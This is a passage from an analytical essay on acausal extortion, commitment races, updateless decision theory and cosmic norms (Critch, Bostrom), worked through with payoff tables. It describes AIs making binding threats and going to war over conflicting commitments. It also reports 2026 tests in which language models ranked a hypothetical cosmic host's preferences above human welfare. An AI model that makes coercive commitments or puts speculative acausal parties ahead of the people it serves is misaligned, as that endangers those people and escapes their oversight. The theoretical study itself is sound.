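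Suppose one kind of punisher leaves refusers alone, and the other threatens everybody and always carries out its threats. If the target can't tell them apart, the threshold for *f* applies to the whole mixture, and refusing is the better policy only if fewer than a fifth of the punishers are the second kind. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where an agent's outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem itself, though they admit they can't yet define this class precisely. A punisher that hurts everyone who refuses, whatever their reasons, seems to be fair in this sense. A functional decision theorist would comply with a punisher that was certain to behave this way.

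### Commitment races

An agent might also make itself unresponsive on purpose. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to yield and won't retaliate, and they yield to credible threats themselves.

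His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time and can still steer. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, but if both do it at the same time, they crash.

Kokotajlo explains that which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that has worked out the other's commitments has to adapt to them, so knowing more can leave it worse off. This gives both agents a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully about their commitments. Adopting an updateless policy is one way to do this, since it amounts to making a large number of commitments at once.

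The threat game has a similar structure if each side chooses a policy. The table gives the target's payoff first.

| Target's policy | Punisher threatens everyone | Punisher threatens only those it expects to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with threats | −4, 10 | −4, 10 |
| Always refuse | −20, −2 | 0, 0 |

The target does best to comply if she knows that the punisher threatens everyone, but the punisher does best to leave her alone if it knows that she always refuses. Each would like the other to adapt, as in Chicken, but the punisher's position is weaker than a driver's. If its commitment doesn't affect what the target does, the punisher never gains more by threatening everyone than by threatening selectively, and it loses 2 whenever she refuses. The commitment is worthwhile only if it has a better than one-in-six chance of making an otherwise defiant target comply.

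A commitment to resist bullying can also cause conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each makes a demand it considers reasonable, and they end up at war.

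Kokotajlo thinks such disasters are rarer among people partly because people find it hard to make binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI that could rewrite its own code might make such a threat binding. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and doesn't argue that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome.

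Yudkowsky replied that rational agents wouldn't reward whoever commits first. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The agent demanding $6 would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so it would gain nothing by committing first.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such situations well. He was less confident about the AIs people will actually build, because their designers might give them a standard decision theory or they might pick up bad habits early on. He also thought threats would become less attractive as more agents learned to resist them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have and could not derive one from first principles.

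### When both sides are updateless

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that a policy like Yudkowsky's would settle the matter. Resisting unfair demands discourages them only if the other side chooses its policy in response. But the agent who resists has deliberately avoided adapting to the other side, and the other side may do the same, reasoning that many agents will give in to a demand that nothing can change.

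Updateless agents can avoid some foolish commitments. If an agent overlooked a reasonable compromise when it first formed its policy, it can later ask what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. DiGiovanni accepts this, but points out that two updateless agents may still each refuse to take the other's demands into account. They are then playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each has a reason to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve.

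Martín Soto made the related argument in 2024 that the best updateless policy depends on an agent's initial beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash. This can easily happen in the threat game. Suppose the target initially believes that only 10 per cent of punishers would punish a refuser. She then expects to lose 2 by refusing and 4 by giving in, so she refuses. The punisher initially believes that a binding threat would make 30 per cent of otherwise defiant targets comply, which gives it an expected gain of 1.6, so it commits to the threat. If they meet, the target loses 20 and the punisher loses 2.

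They would avoid this outcome if each could predict and respond to the other's policy, but at least one would have to be willing to adapt. Accepting the same decision theory is not enough, because, as DiGiovanni observes, two agents can share a theory and still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. He still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of agent would accept fair demands, which makes such demands less risky.

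### Giving in just rarely enough

Yudkowsky's response to the $6 demand suggests a compromise between always refusing and always complying. A target can sometimes give in to threats, as long as she does so too rarely to make threatening her worthwhile. In the threat game, this means keeping her probability of complying, *q*, below one in six.

Suppose she complies 16 per cent of the time. The punisher then loses an average of 0.08 by threatening her. If it threatens her anyway, she expects to lose

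0.16 × 4 + 0.84 × 20 = 17.44,

compared with 20 if she always refused. This is only a small improvement. Yudkowsky could accept the $6 demand much more often because he thought the other agent was entitled to $5 anyway. The punisher isn't entitled to anything, so the target can comply only as often as its losses from punishing her will offset.

If the punisher gains *g* from compliance and loses *k* by punishing, the target has to keep *q*, her probability of complying, below *k*/(*g* + *k*) to make threatening her unprofitable. If the punisher loses almost nothing by punishing, she can hardly ever comply. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so she can pay up to 99.9 per cent of the time without making herself worth blackmailing. If she pays 99.8 per cent of the time, he can expect to gain $998 from payment and lose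 $2,000 from punishing. If he blackmails her by mistake, her expected loss is $2,998, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose if she always refused.

This weakens Schwarz's objection wherever carrying out the threat would badly hurt the blackmailer. The target in Schwarz's example could pay the dollar almost every time and still not be worth threatening. It weakens the objection little when the blackmailer is a superintelligence that can punish people at almost no loss to itself.

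The policy also requires randomness that the threatener can't foresee. If the blackmailer knew how the target's coin would land, he would run his program only when she was going to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story about a man trying to escape Death, who predicts people perfectly. Death can predict a sequence of numbers that only seems random to the man, but a truly random coin gives him a 50 per cent chance of surviving. A distant punisher that can't foresee the target's coin can't see how it landed either, so it can only base its response on how likely she was to comply.

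### Recent debate about acausal extortion

A LessWrong user recently asked for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion. Someone replied that people can choose whether it works, and that they should decide not to act on thoughts about extortion because doing so gives others a motive for it. The user wondered whether that option is always available and feared that the threat had "got to me first in logical time". This is the commitment race problem from the target's side. Someone who has already thought about a punisher can still decide to refuse, but may be less sure that the punisher's policy takes that decision into account.

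Other participants pointed out that rival extorters might make opposite demands. The questioner replied that these needn't cancel out exactly. That is correct, but complying with a demand that is slightly more likely than the others may attract further demands. A participant compared this to Danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, which gave the raiders a reason to return. Suppose complying leads each time to another demand of the same size with probability *r*. The total expected loss from complying is then 4/(1 − *r*), which exceeds the 20 lost through a single punishment when *r* is above 80 per cent.

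People may be bad at refusing threats in practice. In the debate on commitment races, one participant noted that many people give in even to threats that nobody can carry out, and that governments often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learned from people or deferred to them might do the same. Kokotajlo agreed that people handle threats badly, but he expected AIs to do better by default.

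## Norms enforced by many agents that never meet

An agent with a hundred equally valuable trading partners loses a hundredth of its gains from trade if one of them excludes it, and all of its gains if they all do. Many agents might therefore be able to enforce a norm that no single agent could. But they would have to settle on the same norm without discussing it, and each would need a reason to help enforce it.

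### Acausal norms

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that people who think about acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties. He thinks a civilisation would do better to work out what distant civilisations value overall and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. He also thinks these civilisations can jointly influence what they all tolerate. For example, they might adopt norms against harming third parties. A civilisation could support a norm by refusing to take part in certain kinds of trade, which Critch calls an embargo.

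Since the civilisations can't meet to adopt a norm, each has to reason about which norms the others would accept. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like this for a long time. Each civilisation's support for a norm depends on everyone else's, which seems circular. Critch suggests resolving this with Payor's Lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem.

Let E be the statement that everyone supports a certain norm, and let C be the statement "if E has a proof, then E is true". Suppose every agent supports the norm if it finds a proof of C. If E had a proof, C would have one too, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. The agents would then find the proof of C and support the norm, which would make E true. This reasoning shows that if E has a proof, E is true, so it is a proof of C. The agents find it and all support the norm. Unlike the proof of Löb's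 theorem, this argument doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself.

The argument fails if even one agent follows a different rule and doesn't support the norm. E is then false, a sound system can't prove C, and everyone else withholds support too. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of following the rule, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent. A norm for a large universe would need a less demanding condition than unanimity so that it could survive some defections. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond toy cases like FairBot's.

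Critch expects many civilisations to accept norms about respecting boundaries. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. By this standard, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, and civilisations that can't reach Earth should get it before filling the planet with copies of themselves. It is less clear whether such a norm would forbid acausal punishment. A punisher that tortures simulated people does so inside its own territory, so the norm protects them only if they count as having boundaries of their own.

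The reviewer finds the emphasis on boundaries somewhat plausible but says Critch has offered few convincing mathematical models to support it. Another critic argues that boundaries hold on Earth because people who cross them meet resistance and get hurt. If so, respect for boundaries depends on causal enforcement, which distant agents lack. Critch doesn't claim that acausal norms are irresistible. He points out that people often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms.

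### Norms or a merged utility function

Wei Dai, who has long written about updateless decisions, asked Critch why the result would be a set of norms rather than a single combined goal. Each civilisation could work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (which assigns a number to every outcome), and merge that function with everyone else's. He added that much of the acausal economy might consist of AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make its values even harder to guess.

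In reply to the first point, Critch said that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable, so civilisations would need norms about when and how to do it. They might maximise the sum of their utilities or the product, as in the Nash bargaining solution, and the choice affects how much each one gets. Suppose two agents share 10 units of a resource and each values its share at the square root of the amount. Either method gives them 5 units each. If the second agent then comes to value any share three times as much, maximising the sum gives it 9 units and leaves the first with 1. Maximising the product still gives them 5 each, although threats of harm could shift the result, as in Treutlein's two-player game.

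Critch notes that some of the civilisations could also merge with each other in opposition to the merged function, much as players 1 and 2 could leave Treutlein's compromise to pursue the goal they shared. This is a good reason to think that merging requires prior norms, but it doesn't explain why anyone would keep them.

### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related proposal in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), an unfinished draft in outline form. A cosmic host is an entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that contains Earth, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could.

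The host may care about places it can't reach. It can still influence them by controlling other things the inhabitants care about, and by using its model of how the inhabitants act to decide what to do with those things. Suppose the people of a remote planet want there to be great art throughout the universe. A host that wants them to treat their animals well could decide to fill its own galaxies with art only if it predicts that they will. One member of the host might want the animals treated well solely because a second member is modelling the planet and will act on what it finds.

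Such arrangements give people a prudential reason to respect cosmic norms, since their own interests may depend on how far they conform. Some of this dependence could be causal. Bostrom mentions that a civilisation may later meet a more advanced one, or build a superintelligence that joins the host. A simulator that does not interfere now may also be free to do so later. In these cases the host could respond to what people had done, and even a causal decision theorist would have to take that possible response into account.

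Bostrom doesn't say whether a civilisation that ignored the norms would lose benefits or suffer harm, how much it would lose, or which members of the host would impose the penalty. He does say that a cooperative superintelligence could be a valuable trading partner for the host, so exclusion from trade may be the natural reading. Without some idea of the stakes and of how accurate the host's models are, nobody can work out whether conforming is worthwhile.

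Bostrom's moral reasons for conforming don't need enforcement. For example, a guest may have reason to follow a house's rules even if they seem odd, and an immigrant may have reason to obey a law even if nobody would catch her breaking it. He also warns that some of the prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed humanity would no longer have. Player 1's reason to give on the donation ladder depends on uncertainty in the same way.

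An analysis of Bostrom's draft posted on LessWrong in March 2026 distinguishes three ways in which cosmic norms could form. Civilisations in contact could negotiate them, although over interstellar distances they might only be able to check what happened near their borders. A powerful civilisation could influence regions it didn't govern directly, which may take fewer resources than conquering them. Civilisations without contact could also choose policies expecting others to choose similar ones. The analysis treats this last route as the most speculative, because very different civilisations may not share a decision theory or background assumptions. Their models of each other would then be unreliable and their choices only weakly correlated.

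The analysis also reserves the word "norm" for standards that several parties uphold in the expectation that others will too. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it while losing almost nothing is domination. This creates some tension in the idea of a host that enforces norms, because the less it loses by punishing, the more credible its threats are, but the less the arrangement depends on anyone else's agreement. Many advanced civilisations might also take no part because they are hiding, dormant or indifferent to what happens elsewhere.

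### Enforcement among agents who can watch each other

*Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, compares two ways of enforcing cooperation in a group whose members meet repeatedly. The group can respond to a defection by ceasing to cooperate, or it can appoint an enforcer to punish the defector. In the main version of the model, everyone sees what everyone does. Punishing leaves the enforcer worse off, so the group gives him a reason to do it by threatening to stop cooperating for good if he fails to.

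Suppose ten producers each provide 1 unit of benefit per round to the enforcer and to one another, and everyone values a benefit next round at 0.9 times the same benefit now. Future cooperation is then worth 90 to the enforcer, so he will spend up to 90 on punishing a defector. If the other nine producers also stopped cooperating for a round, the defector would lose a further 8.1, but the enforcer would lose 8.1 in future benefits too and would spend at most 81.9 on the punishment.

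If each unit the enforcer gives up takes 2 from the defector, the extra sanction reduces the harm he is willing to inflict by 16.2 and adds only 8.1, so it weakens the threat. If each unit takes only 0.5 from her, the reduction is about 4, so the sanction strengthens the threat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when punishment is effective enough, the group does best to let the enforcer punish each defection once and then resume cooperation immediately. When punishment is less effective, the best arrangement also withholds some cooperation, by ostracising the defector if the group can exclude her alone.

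Appointing an enforcer also makes accidental defections less dangerous. If any defection ends cooperation and each of the ten producers defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the group has nearly a 10 per cent chance of collapse in every round. With an enforcer who fails to punish 1 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, because collapse requires both a producer's defection and the enforcer's failure to punish it. Distant agents could hardly rely on general collapse as a threat, because in a large universe somebody is always defecting and cooperation would never start.

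Distant agents can't directly reproduce the enforcer's incentives either. They don't see whether he punished anyone, and they have no next round in which to respond. At best, they could help an enforcer if they predict that he would punish defectors. But if his threat works, he never has to punish anyone, so they would be judging him on what he would do in a situation that may never arise.

### Who pays

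In the threat game, the punisher gains 10 from compliance and loses 2 by punishing, so it breaks even if its policy changes the behaviour of one target in six. Suppose instead that the norm benefits ten agents by 1 each. If one of them does all the punishing, it gains 1 for every target it influences and still loses 2 for every target it punishes, so its policy must influence two targets in three to break even. If the ten divide the punishing equally, the threshold falls back to one in six, but each would prefer to leave the work to the other nine, and agents that can't observe one another can't tell who is doing so.

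Similar reasoning could solve this problem for agents whose choices are closely correlated, because an agent's own shirking would be evidence that the others are shirking too. Some agents might also punish out of pride. A commenter discussing *Acausal normalcy* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that norms of honour could lead beings to punish defection even at some loss to themselves.

An agent that joins an embargo saves the 2 units it would have spent on helping the target, but a target that predicts the embargo will withhold its own 5 units, so each side gives up a net gain of 3. Suppose the target has 100 trading partners and gains 60 units from the practice they object to. The embargo deters it only if more than 20 of them join. An agent that decides independently of the others would probably give up 3 units and have no effect. Joining makes sense if the agent's choice is good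 evidence about what many others will choose, and if it gains enough when the practice ends.

Like a punisher, a member of an embargo loses the most when the threat fails. If the target gives in, trade goes ahead. If it doesn't, every member has a reason to trade with it anyway, and a target with few remaining partners may offer a member unusually good terms.

### Excluding those who fail to exclude

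If members can ignore an embargo without consequences, the norm may need a second rule against trading with anyone who trades with offenders. PrudentBot applies a limited version of this rule when it refuses to cooperate with a program that cooperates with defectors. A third rule could enforce the second, and so on. A single recursive rule could cover all the levels by requiring agents to deal only with others who follow the same rule.

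Such a rule requires agents to agree about who the offenders are. Suppose two agents both follow the norm sincerely, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of judging a third agent correctly. They reach the same verdict with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The remaining 18 per cent of the time, one of them helps an agent that the other believes it should exclude. If their conduct towards ten other agents matters, they agree about all ten only about 14 per cent of the time. Under a strict rule, they would usually exclude each other, even though neither had done anything wrong.

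The agents could tolerate a few disagreements before excluding anyone, but an agent that wanted to trade with offenders could exploit this. Better predictions would help more. If each agent predicted with 99 per cent accuracy, the two would agree on all ten cases about 82 per cent of the time.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Acausal normalcy*, the same commenter suggests that agents who try to exploit the norms would automatically drop out of the set of cooperators, as they do in evidential cooperation. But like Oesterheld's exclusion rule, automatic exclusion wouldn't give a reluctant member a reason to accept its share of the losses from an embargo.

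### Selecting and learning a norm

A group of agents that could enforce a norm might enforce a bad one. The folk theorem for program games shows that suitable threats can sustain a wide range of outcomes, some of them very unfair, and distant agents have no obvious reason to be more selective. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 potential partners follow one norm, 40 follow another, and each group excludes anyone who follows the other's. If every exchange is worth 3, the first norm brings her 180 and the second 120. She should follow the first unless complying with it loses her at least 60 more than complying with the second would, no matter how much better the second norm is.

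But she would have to know which norm was more common. Critch's answer involves Schelling points, which are options that people pick without communicating because they expect others to pick them too. What is common tends to become a Schelling point for what agents accept as desirable, which makes it more common still. This could explain how a norm stays in place after most agents have adopted it, but it is less help to an agent trying to guess from one planet what is common everywhere else.

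The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* imagines that most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown on Earth. There would then be a norm against the spirals, and humans would not know about it. It is also unclear whose interests the norms protect. Other civilisations might not regard humans as advanced enough to count, or they might already regard humans as defectors, whom others may treat badly, because of how humans treat animals.

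Different ways of counting votes could also favour different norms. Bostrom lists several, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy. If one crowded civilisation contains 80 per cent of all people and two small ones contain the rest, the crowded one wins a vote by population, but the small ones can outvote it if each civilisation gets one vote. Bostrom says people shouldn't simply choose the method they find fairest and insist on it, but that advice is hard to follow without knowing which method the host uses.

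Critch thinks the norms probably allow civilisations time to discover them, because everyone would prefer norms they can discover in time. Enforcers would also have a reason to allow this time, since punishing an agent who couldn't have known a rule doesn't deter others who can't know it either. But if enforcers excuse ignorance, agents who expect a rule to be burdensome have a reason not to look for it, just as Roko's argument gave people a reason to avoid the subject of existential risk.

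An agent may have reason to follow a norm even if she is unsure what it requires. In the example where an agent loses 2 by cooperating and gains 5 from being helped, suppose detection is perfect and only those who follow the true norm are helped. She then has reason to act on her best guess if she is more than 40 per cent confident in it. Bostrom thinks humans know little about what cosmic norms require and that a superintelligence would be better at finding out. He gives this as one reason the host might want humanity to build one. According to the March 2026 analysis, reasoning alone may not reveal whether the host exists, and a superintelligence might also need astronomical evidence.

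In exploratory tests from 2026, a researcher gave language models a set of principles that put a 90 per cent probability on the existence of a cosmic host, then had them choose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's preferences in 30 fictional dilemmas. Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 35 per cent of its answers, up from 18 per cent without the principles, while Claude Opus 4.6's share changed by only 3 percentage points. A text about choosing policies for agents in general, which didn't mention aliens or simulations, shifted Gemini's answers even further. Most of the tests used only three runs, and the researcher couldn't tell how much the models were reasoning rather than matching patterns in the text. The results give some information about the models' habits but are not evidence that cosmic norms exist.

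### Enforcers with opposite demands

Enforcers who disagree about a norm may threaten the same agent for opposite choices. Suppose that performing some act lowers a target's payoff by 4. One possible enforcer punishes those who don't perform it, and another punishes those who do. Both predict perfectly and always carry out their threats, but the target is unsure whether either exists. She takes non-causal dependence into account and treats the enforcers' policies as fixed. The table shows her expected payoffs.

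| Enforcer that demands the act | Enforcer that forbids it | If she performs it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% likely, harm of 20 | 30% likely, harm of 20 | −10 | −6 |
| 50% likely, harm of 20 | 40% likely, harm of 20 | −12 | −10 |
| 50% likely, harm of 20 | 20% likely, harm of 20 | −8 | −10 |
| 50% likely, harm of 20 | 20% likely, harm of 50 | −14 | −10 |

In the first row, the threats cancel exactly, and she declines to act because acting costs 4. In the second, the demand for the act is more likely, but the difference is worth only 2, which is less than the cost. In the third, it is worth 6, so she performs the act. In the last, the less likely enforcer threatens a greater harm and the threats cancel again. With harms of *H*₁ and *H*₂ and probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, she should perform the act when

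*p*₁*H*₁ − *p*₂*H*₂ > 4.

Even when the threats offset each other and leave her incentives unchanged, they may still harm her. In the first row, she expects to lose 6 by declining, which she would also have done if neither enforcer existed.

Very large harms make exact cancellation less likely. If both enforcers threaten a harm of 10 million, a difference of one in a million between their probabilities changes her expected harm by 10, enough to make her comply. But she would need to know which enforcer was more likely, and nobody can estimate the probabilities of unknown minds that precisely. If she has no idea which way the difference goes, the difference she should expect is zero.

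More enforcers don't guarantee a balance either. If 100 equally powerful enforcers each chose their demand by tossing a coin, one side would typically outnumber the other by about eight. The imbalance gives the target no reason to favour either demand unless she has evidence about which side is larger.

The enforcers may prefer to avoid such a contest. In the first row, the enforcer that demands the act gains nothing from its threat and has to use resources to punish her. If it expects this, it has no reason to threaten her, and its rival then has nothing to counteract. Bostrom observes that two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Distant enforcers might likewise all be better off under a norm against threats, but they would need some way to enforce that norm too.

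A target who faces opposite demands can't defy both enforcers, because whatever she does will satisfy one of them. She can still adopt a policy of doing what she would have done if neither had made a demand. Enforcers that threaten only those they expect to influence would then leave her alone. The policy could leave her worse off against enforcers that punish regardless, as it would in the third row of the table.
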